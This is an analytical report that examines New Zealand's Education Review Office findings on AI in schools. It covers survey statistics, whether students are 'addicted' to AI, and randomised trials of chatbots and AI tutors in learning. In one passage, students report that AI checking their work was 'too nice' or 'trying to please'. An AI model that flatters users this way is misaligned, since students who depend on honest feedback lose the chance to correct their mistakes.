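The last of ERO's 16 findings is that how students use AI "shapes the impact on their learning". According to ERO, teachers and students report better effects when students use AI to generate ideas, solve problems and check work "rather than to produce work for them". The report's evidence for this finding is weaker than the wording suggests, though the finding may be true.

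The Education Review Office (ERO) looked at whether people who reported a particular use of AI answered questions about its effects differently from people who did not. The table lists the links that ERO describes in its chapter on impacts.

| Skill | Who answered | Reported use of AI | Compared with those who did not report that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Primary teachers | Problem solving; making information more accessible | More likely to report improvement |
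| Critical thinking | Secondary teachers | Problem solving | More likely to report improvement |
| Critical thinking | Secondary students | Checking work; generating ideas | More than twice as likely to report improvement |
| Independent learning | Secondary teachers | Generating ideas | Almost twice as likely to report improvement |
| Independent learning | Secondary students | Checking work; problem solving | Almost three times as likely to report improvement |
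| Creative thinking | Secondary teachers | Generating ideas | More than twice as likely to report improvement |
| Creative thinking | Secondary teachers | Writing support | More than twice as likely to report harm |
| Creative thinking | Secondary students | Writing essays; problem solving; generating ideas | More than twice as likely to report improvement |

The Education Review Office (ERO) found no type of AI use that was associated with more reports of harm to critical thinking, in either primary or secondary schools. This weakens the claim that producing work with AI is what causes the harm. It also conflicts with the summary edition, where ERO explains the higher level of concern in secondary schools as "reflecting both amount and kinds of use".

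Only one link in the table supports the contrast with having AI produce the work. Secondary teachers who said their students used AI for writing support were more likely to think it harmed creative thinking. But students who have AI write essays were more likely to say their creative thinking had improved. If a link between two survey answers were enough to establish an effect, ERO would also have to conclude that having AI write essays improves students' creative thinking.

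Finding 16 also attributes teachers' concerns to "current, unplanned use". ERO does not report whether teachers in schools with a strategic approach saw less harm than teachers elsewhere. Without that comparison, the survey is not evidence that better planning would lower the 57 percent figure.

### What "more than twice as likely" means

A doubling sounds like a large effect, but it depends on the starting point. Among secondary students, 66 percent use AI to check their work and 18 percent say it has improved their critical thinking. If those who check work with AI are exactly twice as likely to report improvement, and *r* is the rate among those who don't, then

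0.66 × 2*r* + 0.34 × *r* = 18 percent,

so *r* is about 11 percent, and the rate among the students who check their work is about 22 percent. Nearly four in five of them still do not say that AI has improved their thinking. Some secondary students told ERO that AI was not much good at checking anyway, because it was "too nice" or "trying to please".

The phrase could also refer to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a chance of 75 percent means odds of three to one. In a technical appendix, the Education Review Office describes the regression models it used, which estimate how one thing varies with another while holding certain other things constant. The usual kind for yes-or-no answers gives its results as odds. The distinction hardly matters when few people report an effect. Doubling the odds in the example above would give about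 12 and 21 percent instead of 11 and 22.

The report's wording could mean either that teachers who reported students using AI for writing support were twice as likely as other teachers to see harm, or that their odds of seeing harm were twice as high. The two readings differ a lot when many people report an effect, and 66 percent of secondary teachers said AI harmed creative thinking. If half of these secondary teachers reported students using AI for writing support, doubled likelihood would give rates of 88 percent for that half and 44 percent for the rest. Doubled odds would give about 74 and 58 percent, a much smaller difference.

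Some of the links are based on few people's answers. About 12 percent of secondary teachers, a little over 50 people, reported any improvement in critical thinking. ERO may also have tested many more links than it describes. If it tested eight uses of AI against three skills, separately for teachers and students at both levels of schooling, it ran 96 tests. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about five would be statistically significant by chance even if no real links existed. ERO describes 13, more than chance alone would probably produce, but any one of the weaker links could be a fluke.

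### Why the links do not show cause

Even a strong and reliable link between students' answers to two questions would not show that one way of using AI improves thinking. Students who like AI probably use it for more things and are also more willing to say it has helped them, which alone can produce the pattern ERO found.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 secondary students, AI has not changed anyone's critical thinking, and half of the students like AI. Of the 500 who like it, 90 percent use it to check their work and 30 percent believe it has improved their thinking. Of the 500 who don't, 40 percent use it to check their work and 6 percent believe it has improved their thinking. Within each group, this belief is equally common among students who check their work with AI and those who don't.

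| | Use AI to check work | Do not use AI to check work |
|---|---|---|
| Students who like AI | 450 | 50 |
| Students who do not like AI | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 |
| Say their thinking improved | 147 | 33 |
| Share who say so | 23 percent | 9 percent |

In this invented school, 65 percent of students use AI to check their work and 18 percent say their thinking has improved, nearly the same shares as in ERO's survey. Students who use AI this way are more than twice as likely as the others to report improvement, although AI has had no effect on anyone's thinking. A regression model could remove this false link only if ERO had asked students how much they liked AI and included their answers.

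The causation could also run the other way. Students who already think carefully are more likely to check their work, with or without AI. They may use AI well because they are good at thinking, in which case telling other students to use AI the same way would achieve less than the survey might lead readers to expect.

Another weakness is that each teacher's answers describe many students at once. The students who use AI for problem solving may not be the ones whose critical thinking the teacher says has improved. A teacher who is optimistic about AI may also be more likely to call something "problem solving" when a colleague would call it copying.

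ERO's idea may still be right. Asking AI to find weaknesses in an argument seems likely to require more thought than asking it to write the argument, and the experiments discussed later in the report can test whether it does.

### Which wording does the evidence support?

The report's main result is that 72 percent of the secondary teachers and 41 percent of the primary teachers who answered ERO's survey in early 2026 said AI had had a negative effect on students' critical thinking. The full report's heading, that half of teachers "think" AI is having this effect, is also fair, though the actual figure was 57 percent. The Otago Daily Times headline goes further than these results support.

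Finding 16 also overstates the evidence when it says that the way students use AI "shapes" what they learn. The survey shows only that people who report certain uses of AI are more likely to report benefits. In the media release, the head of the Education Review Office went further and said that without consistent guidance AI can lead students to "bypass learning entirely". Teachers and students described this happening on particular tasks, but the survey provides no evidence of how often it happens or whether guidance prevents it.

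The students' 21 percent is also not proof that teachers are exaggerating, because the survey could neither detect nor rule out a decline in critical thinking. Since 72 percent of secondary teachers say they see a problem, there is good reason to test for it.

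## Are students addicted to AI?

The report contains no evidence that students are addicted to AI. The word "addictive" came from one primary school student, and the Otago Daily Times put it in a headline. Many older students in other countries feel that they depend on AI, but mostly in the sense that their work would be harder without it. Clinicians require much more than that to call something an addiction.

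### One student's remark

The Education Review Office (ERO) quotes a primary school student who called AI addictive and said that "if you use it once then you just can't stop using it". The student said they could think for themselves but had to use AI for "anything more in depth", because "I can't think that deep". ERO doesn't identify the student further or give their age, which tool they used, how often they used it or what question they were answering. The quotation appears in the chapter on how students use AI, among the findings on inappropriate use in everyday learning. The paragraph before it is about strong writers hiding their AI use better than weak ones, and ERO doesn't comment on the quotation itself.

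The Education Review Office (ERO) never calls AI addictive in its own voice, and its media release doesn't contain the word. In the report, ERO writes of "overreliance", of students who worry about becoming dependent, and of parents who fear an "unhealthy attachment" to AI tools. It also uses "over-reliance" about teachers, without implying addiction. Some teachers thought that leaning on AI for planning could make their job less creative and less rewarding.

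The report's survey results do not measure addiction or dependence. ERO reports which tasks students use AI for, whether they like using it, how confident they are with it, whether they have broken the rules and how they think it affects their learning, but not how often they use it. To measure addiction, ERO would have had to ask whether students had tried and failed to cut down, what they had given up for AI, and what harm had followed.

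The student's remark is also wrong as a general claim, because ERO heard from secondary students who use AI only occasionally, for example when they are short of time.

### What clinicians mean by addiction

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors in many countries use for diagnosis. Its current edition lists two behavioural addictions, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. It has no entry for AI addiction, so gaming disorder is the nearest comparison. The table compares the WHO's requirements for diagnosing gaming disorder with what the student said.

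| Requirement for gaming disorder | What it could look like with AI | What the student said |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control over the activity | Repeatedly trying to stop or cut down, and failing | "You just can't stop", with no example of trying |
| Increasing priority over other interests and daily activities | Dropping sport, friends or sleep to use AI | Nothing |
| Continuing or escalating despite negative consequences | Using AI more after it has caused trouble at school or home | Possibly "I can't think that deep", if AI is the cause |
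| Significant impairment in important areas of life, normally over at least 12 months | A long period of failing at school or falling out with family because of AI use | Nothing |

A clinician needs all of these to make a diagnosis, and frequent use alone is not enough. The student's words relate to the first and perhaps the third. Even the evidence of poor control is weak, because people also say "you can't stop" about crisps and television series, and the student used "you" to mean anyone.

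The third is harder to judge. If AI had weakened the child's ability to think through difficult questions, and the child kept using it, that would be continued use despite harm. But a ten-year-old who can't think "that deep" may always have struggled with hard questions, as most ten-year-olds do, and may use AI for that reason. The quotation isn't enough to show which came first or to rule out a real problem, so a psychologist who heard it from a patient would ask more questions.

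Gaming disorder is also an imperfect model for using AI for schoolwork. Someone with the disorder spends more and more time on games, leaving less for everything else. A student who has AI write a history paragraph usually wants to spend less time on the task, and may use the time saved for other activities. The likely harm is lost practice at writing and reasoning, which could be considerable even if the student has none of the symptoms the WHO describes.

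### Habit, overreliance and lost confidence

Habit is one of several more ordinary things that can look like addiction. A habit is something a person does in a familiar situation without much thought. One secondary student told ERO that AI use is "totally normalised, you don't really even think about using it", but that student may be perfectly able to stop.

Surveys of how often young people use AI are mostly evidence about habit. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reported on interviews by the polling company Survation with 2,087 teenagers. Sixty percent used generative AI, and 23 percent of those users (about 14 percent of all the teenagers) used it daily or almost daily. EAB (2026), an American education consultancy, found that 89 percent of the high school students it surveyed had used AI tools, and that one in four of these users (about 22 percent of the whole sample)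 did so at least daily. EAB called this a move from "experimentation to habit". Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) found that about one in five American college students use AI daily for coursework, with a rate of 27 percent for men and 17 percent for women.

Daily users are a substantial minority in all three surveys. How often they use AI is weak evidence of whether they could stop, and a student whose course requires AI every day would also count as a daily user.

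Overreliance means using AI so much, or so uncritically, that a student's own skill or judgement suffers. A student can overrely on AI without craving it. A primary student imagined classmates asking, "Why do I have to do that if I can just use AI?" Those classmates would be weighing effort, which is quite sensible if their only aim is to finish the work. Most educators seem to fear overreliance. In Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026), 95 percent of American college faculty feared that students would rely on AI too much. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which surveyed 1,054 British undergraduates, concluded that AI gives some students more time for deeper learning, while for others it "risks becoming a crutch".

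Loss of confidence is a separate problem, because students can lose confidence in an ability they still have. This may best describe the child ERO quoted, who said "I can't think that deep" and "I have to use" AI. Fifty-seven percent of primary students and 66 percent of secondary students told ERO they were confident using AI for learning. The report has no figure for how confident they are without it, which would have been more useful here.

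A teacher could tell overreliance from lost confidence by taking AI away for a lesson, though this would not establish that a student was addicted. An overreliant student would do the work badly, while one who had only lost confidence might be surprised to do it well.

### Questionnaires for AI dependence

Psychologists have begun to write questionnaires that try to measure dependence on AI. Typically, people rate how far they agree with a set of statements, and the researchers add up the ratings. In *Development and validation of a scale for dependence on artificial intelligence in university students* (2024), Wilter Morales-García and colleagues tested five such statements on 528 students. One is about feeling unprotected without access to AI, and another is about worrying that one will be left behind in tasks or projects without it. The second worry would be reasonable for a student whose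 classmates all use AI, whether or not that student has a problem.

The best-known figures for school-age children come from *AI Technology Panic*, by Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 3,843 adolescents, with an average age of about 13, twice. They classed 17 percent as dependent on AI the first time and 24 percent the second. Adolescents with more mental health problems at the start were more likely to be dependent later, but dependence at the start did not predict later mental health problems. Using AI to escape from difficulties or for company helped explain the link, but using it to get things done, which is the kind of use ERO studied, did not. The researchers thought panic about AI dependence was unwarranted for now.

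Percentages like 17 and 24 depend on where researchers set the cut-off, and they are not rates of illness. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 students really had an addiction to AI, and that a questionnaire correctly identified 18 of them but also flagged 10 percent of the other 980. It would flag

18 + 98 = 116 students,

or nearly 12 percent of the group, and only about one in six of those would have an addiction. The numbers are invented. With real AI questionnaires nobody can do this calculation properly, because there is no agreed diagnosis against which to check the answers.

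In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux argued that researchers had taken the symptoms of substance addiction, reworded them for ChatGPT and then found "ChatGPT addiction", without good evidence that users suffered serious harm or impairment. They thought this risked labelling ordinary heavy use of a helpful tool as a disorder.

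An earlier experiment shows how easily that can happen. For *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2020), Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded statements from well-known social media addiction scales to be about spending time with friends in person. The usual scoring rules classified 69 percent of participants as addicted to their friends. The questionnaire had passed the standard statistical checks, including giving similar results when people retook it four weeks later. Those checks can show that a questionnaire gives consistent results, but not that it measures an illness.

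A partial reply is that dependence can be worth measuring even if it isn't a disorder. Ala Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *LLM-D12*, a 12-statement questionnaire they tested on 526 people in the United Kingdom. They too were dissatisfied with scales copied from addiction research. Six of the statements cover instrumental dependency, which is relying on AI for decisions and mental work, and six cover treating it as something like a companion. They say a high score doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong, but may reflect a level of reliance that could become a problem in some circumstances.

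The reply is partly persuasive, because a school would want to know that a student can no longer plan an essay alone, whether or not a psychiatrist would call that addiction. But accepting the reply means dropping the headline's claim that students are addicted. The participants in that study were also not primary school children, so its questionnaire would need retesting before anyone used it with ten-year-olds.

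### Students who say they depend on AI

New Zealand has very little evidence on how dependent students feel on AI. Leaders at a large primary school, the first case study by the Education Review Office (ERO), surveyed and interviewed students in Years 7 and 8. Some students worried about using AI "too much", but ERO doesn't say how many. The larger surveys are American, and their respondents are mostly much older.

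The most striking source is Fizz's *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a press release from a social media company whose app serves American college campuses. Among students who use AI several times a day, 68 percent told Fizz that their schoolwork would become much harder without it, and 40 percent said the same of their day-to-day life. Fizz describes these students as "becoming dependent", but it surveyed them only once, so it can't show a change over time. A student could also truthfully say that schoolwork would be much harder without a laptop, which wouldn't necessarily mean the student was addicted to it. Some people may have misread the question, since 4 percent of students who never use AI also said that their schoolwork would be much harder without it.

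The title is the weakest part. Fizz does not report asking anyone whether they had tried to quit. It reports that 56 percent of students would permanently ban AI, but only one in five of those who use it several times a day would. The heaviest users therefore give the least support to the idea of a generation that wants to stop and can't.

A student who uses AI heavily but would ban it isn't necessarily addicted. The student might believe that everyone would learn more without AI, but that cutting back alone would mean getting worse grades than classmates. It would then be sensible to use AI every day and still vote to ban it. Some of Fizz's results fit this explanation. Forty-seven percent of the heaviest users felt significant pressure to use AI because they feared falling behind in the job market. Among the students who wanted a ban, 35 percent cited environmental damage and data centres,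 which are unrelated to self-control.

Other results are more worrying. Thirty-nine percent of the heaviest users had turned to AI when stressed, anxious or alone. Huang and colleagues linked similar use, for escape and company, to dependence, but students who had done this only once could also answer yes. Thirty-nine percent of daily users said AI had made them question their own abilities or intelligence, compared with 12 percent of students who never use it. AI may have undermined their confidence, or students who already doubted themselves may have turned to it more.

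Fizz's sample may also be skewed, because only 5,282 of the 9,727 students who answered the first question finished the survey, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to finish. *The Next Web's The student “AI revolt” is mostly a myth (2026)* describes nearly the opposite mood at one business school in Washington, where students mainly wanted to be taught to use AI well. Both could be accurate, since Gallup found that business students are among the most frequent AI users, and frequent users in Fizz's survey were much less keen on a ban.

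News reports sometimes add the idea of dependence themselves. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) lists "AI dependence" among students' concerns, citing an Inside Higher Ed survey of 1,038 college students. In that survey, 40 percent of students were concerned about AI reducing their own and their peers' ability to think independently. That is a worry about skills rather than dependence, and the wording doesn't separate students who feel it has happened to them from those who were thinking of other people.

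A Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation covered people closer in age to New Zealand's secondary students. K-12 Dive reports that Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. Eight in ten said that relying on AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder in the future, according to MeriTalk SLG. Many used AI anyway. Although that sounds like the WHO's third criterion, the harm was only predicted, and people often accept future harm for present convenience.

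In an interview about that survey with Education Week (2026), the speaker said students feel pressure to be familiar with AI for their education and work, even if it makes them nervous or angry. Anger and anxiety were the most common feelings about AI among those surveyed. Young people as a whole were not using it more often than a year earlier, although their schools and workplaces were. Some individuals may have been using it more and more, which an average may not show, but there was no general escalation of the kind the word "addictive" suggests.

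## What happens to learning when students are given AI in experiments?

Students usually get better marks while they have AI. When researchers take the AI away and test them again, the results range from a clear loss to a moderate gain. The result seems to depend largely on whether the students used AI to understand the work or to avoid doing it. Hardly any experiments have tested critical thinking as a general skill, so the research can't confirm or refute what New Zealand's teachers told the Education Review Office (ERO).

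### How AI can raise marks and reduce learning

People learn a mental skill mostly by using it. A student who tries to remember a method, attempts a problem, finds a mistake and corrects it is more likely to solve the next problem alone. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. Offloading a task does no harm when the student isn't trying to learn it. A calculator saves time in a lesson about electrical circuits, but in a lesson about long division it does the task students are there to learn.

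Suppose a Year 10 student has ten equations to solve for homework, starting with 3*x* + 7 = 22. Working alone, she forgets to subtract 7 from the right-hand side and gets *x* = 22/3. She puts this back into the equation, sees that it doesn't fit and works out why. She makes the same mistake twice more before she learns to avoid it, and finishes with seven right answers out of ten.

With a chatbot, she types in each equation and copies the answer. She gets ten out of ten, and every solution makes sense as she reads it. A week later she sits a test without AI. The first question is 4*x* − 9 = 15, and she has to choose the first step herself. She has practised recognising a correct step but not producing one, so she may well do worse than if she had done the homework herself and got seven out of ten. She could instead have asked the chatbot only why 22/3 was wrong. That might have saved her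 half an hour of being stuck, and she would still have solved the other nine equations herself.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put both possibilities into a mathematical model. A student preparing an essay puts effort *r* into reading and *w* into writing. Both produce knowledge, *K*, and the quality of the essay, *Q*, depends on the writing and on what the student knows:

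*K* = *ar* + *bw*

*Q* = *w* + *cK*

The student values both knowledge and a good essay, but each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. AI can act as a tutor, which raises *a*, so the student learns more from each unit of reading. AI can also write the essay, in which case the student's effort no longer improves it and the only reason left to work is to learn.

We can compare the two uses by setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 1, giving knowledge and essay quality equal weight, and letting a tutor double *a*. Without AI, a unit of writing is worth 3 to the student because it improves the essay directly, adds to knowledge, and improves the essay again through that knowledge. If the burden of one more unit equals the effort already made, the student stops at *w* = 3. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

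| Use of AI | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutor only | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Writes the essay only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The numbers are only an illustration of how experiments with the same chatbot can reach opposite average results, depending on how many students use it in each way. A student who uses it both ways could hand in a much better essay and learn exactly as much as without AI.

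### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that AI "improves learning" may refer to students' marks on work they did with AI, or to how well they later do on the same material without it. It may also refer to critical thinking, which students should be able to apply to unfamiliar problems in any subject. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) studied 153 students who were learning to write mathematical proofs. Researchers randomly gave 75 of them early access to an AI chatbot and AI feedback on homework. Those students' homework marks were 2.56 points higher than the others', after adjustment for earlier homework. This advantage did not carry over to the next exam, taken without AI, where they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

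*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the wider research. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but the effects on their later independent work were mixed. Only 20 of the more than 800 papers in the collection it reviewed offered strong evidence of cause and effect.

### High school mathematics in Turkey

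*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with school students, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly divided about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in Grades 9 to 11, into three groups. In four 90-minute sessions, the students practised maths problems and then took a test without help. One group practised with textbooks and other ordinary materials. Another used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, a version the researchers had set up with teachers' input to give hints but not answers.

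KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

The 17 percent is relative to the textbook group's mark, so it does not mean 17 marks out of 100. Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to 0.19 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's marks are, and here it was 0.277. If full marks were 1, the loss was

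0.19 × 0.277 ≈ 0.053,

or about five marks out of 100. Since that is 17 percent of the textbook group's mark, the textbook group must have averaged about 31 and the chatbot group about 26. A student ranked in the middle of a group of 100 would drop seven or eight places. That is a substantial cost for a few hours of practice, though smaller than "17 percent worse" may suggest.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", much like the student who copied her equations. The trial shows that students with the chatbot learned less from practising than their classmates did, but not that anyone lost a skill they already had. The result for the tutor is also less encouraging than it first looks. Students solved more than twice as many practice problems with it, but became no better at solving them alone.

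### Experiments in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes tested American undergraduates with an ordinary chatbot and got the opposite result. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They chose at random which students could use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Everyone took a short test straight afterwards, then returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, all without AI.

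On the first test, students without AI answered 56 percent of the questions correctly, and those who had been free to use it scored 7 percentage points higher. A week later, the averages were 50 and 54 percent. The AI group's second essays were also 0.24 standard deviations better. These later results are less certain than the first ones because, if AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about seven or eight times in 100.

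The students who used AI seem not to have noticed the benefit, since they rated their own knowledge no higher than the students without AI rated theirs. Those without it guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by about 26 percentage points, more than six times the estimated effect. The students in ERO's survey also had to judge AI's effect on their own thinking, and they had no test to go by.

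The time limit may also have helped. Most students used all 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, students who finish early with AI can stop working instead of spending the extra time reading and searching.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with a strong form of human teaching, in which students work through problems together in class and get feedback from the lecturer. The 194 students were taking an introductory physics course at Harvard that is normally taught this way. Each had one lesson in class and one with the tutor, in random order. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

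The tutor was far more specialised than a general chatbot. KQED reports that it encouraged students to try a problem before revealing the answer, and that Kestin loaded it with the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The Harvard researchers argue that unguided ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. The gains they measured were immediate, so they don't show what students remembered a month later.

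### Trials in schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, tested an after-school English programme in Nigeria. Researchers picked participants at random from first-year senior secondary students who had expressed interest. Over six weeks, they attended twelve 90-minute sessions in computer labs, where they used Microsoft Copilot with a teacher's guidance. The students gained 0.31 standard deviations on a test that combined English with knowledge of AI and digital skills. They gained 0.24 in English alone and 0.21 on the school's regular exam.

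The comparison students did not attend the sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of Copilot and eighteen hours of extra English. A teacher with a good textbook might have achieved some of the same gain.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a much longer trial, lasting two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students used the learning website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. The researchers had set the tutor to coach students rather than give them answers. The students' maths improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what students gain from Khan Academy without AI. Almost everyone tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and did not use it in 83 percent of the exercise sessions that included a wrong answer. Most of the students'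 messages were just answers or clicks on suggested questions.

Contractor and Reyes also reviewed 14 randomised trials in which researchers compared students with and without AI and then tested both groups without it. The table lists the five that involved school-age students, with the Turkish trial on two rows, and adds the Tennessee trial.

| Where | Students and subject | AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
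|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 839, Grades 9 to 11, maths | Plain chatbot, four sessions | −0.19 |
| Turkey | Same trial | Tutor giving hints, four sessions | −0.01 |
| Nigeria | 759, senior secondary, English | Copilot with a teacher, six weeks | +0.24 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,423, Grades 7 and 8, maths | Google's Guided Learning in half of lessons, eight weeks | +0.26 |
| China | 349, Grade 10, physics | Hints and feedback on homework, five weeks | +0.03 to +0.21, none clearly above zero |
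| Programming study | 69, aged 10 to 17 | Code-writing AI, ten sessions | −0.05 at once; +0.41 a week later, but uncertain |
| Tennessee | 18 middle schools, maths | Khanmigo, two years | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |

The students in the programming study did 1.67 standard deviations better than the comparison group while they had AI. They kept almost none of that advantage in the first test without it. This is one of the clearest examples in the research of the gap between performance and learning.

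Across all 14 trials, the average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which makes it hard to argue that AI generally harms learning. But the average combines groups as different as dental students in Cyprus and 12-year-olds in Sierra Leone, so it is a poor guide to what one class should expect. The clearest gains in schools came from Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where students used AI in organised lessons or sessions, though a Google team was testing a Google product in Sierra Leone.

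Evidence for primary schools is thinner. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI and maths learning, includes a study of 51 primary students with an effect of 1.46 standard deviations. An effect that large would move a child from the middle of a group of 100 to about seventh place, which is hard to believe of any teaching method. It also lists a study of 60 secondary students with an effect of 1.62 and another of 86 with an effect of −0.40. Results this extreme and inconsistent are common in small studies, so none of these three is a good guide for a school.

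In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues studied a far larger group, 8,647 primary students in rural China, but they tested software that adapts practice to each child rather than a chatbot. Researchers at Peking University registered a trial closer to ERO's concerns, *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025), to study generative AI as homework help. They planned to finish in July 2026.

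Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update of the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none. The reviewers still call the evidence "sparse" and warn against applying it broadly even within the United States.

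### What decides between benefit and harm?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give students the same AI but steer some of them towards using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them the steered students did better on a later test than students who used the AI as they liked. In Turkey, the tutor's hints raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Requiring secondary students to take notes raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14, written guidance by 0.22, and a structured series of prompts by 0.78 in a small study of undergraduates.

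Withholding answers is not enough to improve learning, though. At the Technical University of Munich, beginners in programming did an exercise with either an AI tutor that gave hints, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI. There is also some evidence against the idea that students should always try without AI first. In Berlin, economics students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session gained 0.34 standard deviations. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13, which could have been due to chance.

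Simple advice may not change much either. At the University of Nottingham, students learning Esperanto used ChatGPT with or without a short written guide on learning with it. Students given the guide pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not score higher on the exam. Another experiment found a benefit from written guidance, so the question isn't settled, but schools can't assume that telling students how to use AI will be enough.

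In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent asked only for help such as explanations and feedback, 9 percent only had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. Those who only had it do the work wrote first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, working alone, their essays were, if anything, slightly worse.

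That fits the mechanism well, but the 9 percent were only about seven students. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who cared less about the topic may have been more likely to have it do the work. The links ERO's survey found between uses of AI and benefits have the same weakness. Experiments in which researchers controlled how students used AI are better evidence.

AI can also affect learning by changing how much students participate. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Access to an AI tutor built into their courses lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the university's online learning system by 0.90. Final grades combine different kinds of work, so they don't show precisely what the students failed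 to learn. But students who participate less in a course will probably learn less, even if its tutor explains things well. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this with a study by the same researcher that found tentative signs that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle school students.

An AI tutor that gives only hints also needs a way to help students who remain stuck. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), no earlier study seems to have examined whether such tutors adapt their help when this happens. If the third hint is no more useful than the first, a student may reasonably give up or open an ordinary chatbot. One answer is to have human tutors supervise the AI, as in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a study of students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary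 schools. The paper acknowledges that measuring longer-term learning would take a different kind of study. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes research in which an AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

Together, the experiments suggest that AI helps when students still do the part of the task the lesson is meant to teach, and spend any time they save on learning more. Hints, compulsory note-taking and a teacher in the room make this more likely, but don't guarantee it.

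### The essay study with brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues, seems at first to be the most direct evidence that AI weakens thinking. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The brains of those using ChatGPT were less engaged. In a fourth session, ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

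Less brain activity during assisted writing is unsurprising, and it isn't evidence of harm, just as a heart working less hard in a lift than on the stairs isn't evidence of heart damage. The more interesting question is whether the ChatGPT users did worse once they had to write alone. The fourth session could have tested this, but only 18 people took part, split between the two kinds of switch. With about nine in each group, one or two unusual writers could change the result.

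In a published comment, other researchers question the study's sample size and EEG analysis, point out inconsistencies in the reported results, and say the paper gives too little detail for others to reproduce the analyses. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity*, scientists also warn against reading too much into such a small experiment. Even a larger version would measure adults' brain activity while they write essays, which would not show that a 14-year-old has become worse at critical thinking.

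### Has anyone tested critical thinking?

Hardly any experiments have tested whether AI affects critical thinking in the sense that worried ERO's teachers. A proper test would ask students to judge unfamiliar arguments or evidence, and researchers would first check that its scores reflect that skill. They would then have randomly chosen students use AI for months and compare them with the rest. All the school trials in the table tested maths, English, physics or programming. A student who learned less algebra in such a trial did not necessarily become worse at spotting weak arguments.

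The closest evidence comes from the second essays that Contractor and Reyes collected. The questions asked students to analyse, compare and support their views with evidence. Students who had used AI a week earlier did best on the use of evidence, by 0.35 standard deviations. But they were writing about a topic they had already studied, so the result may show only that they knew more about it.

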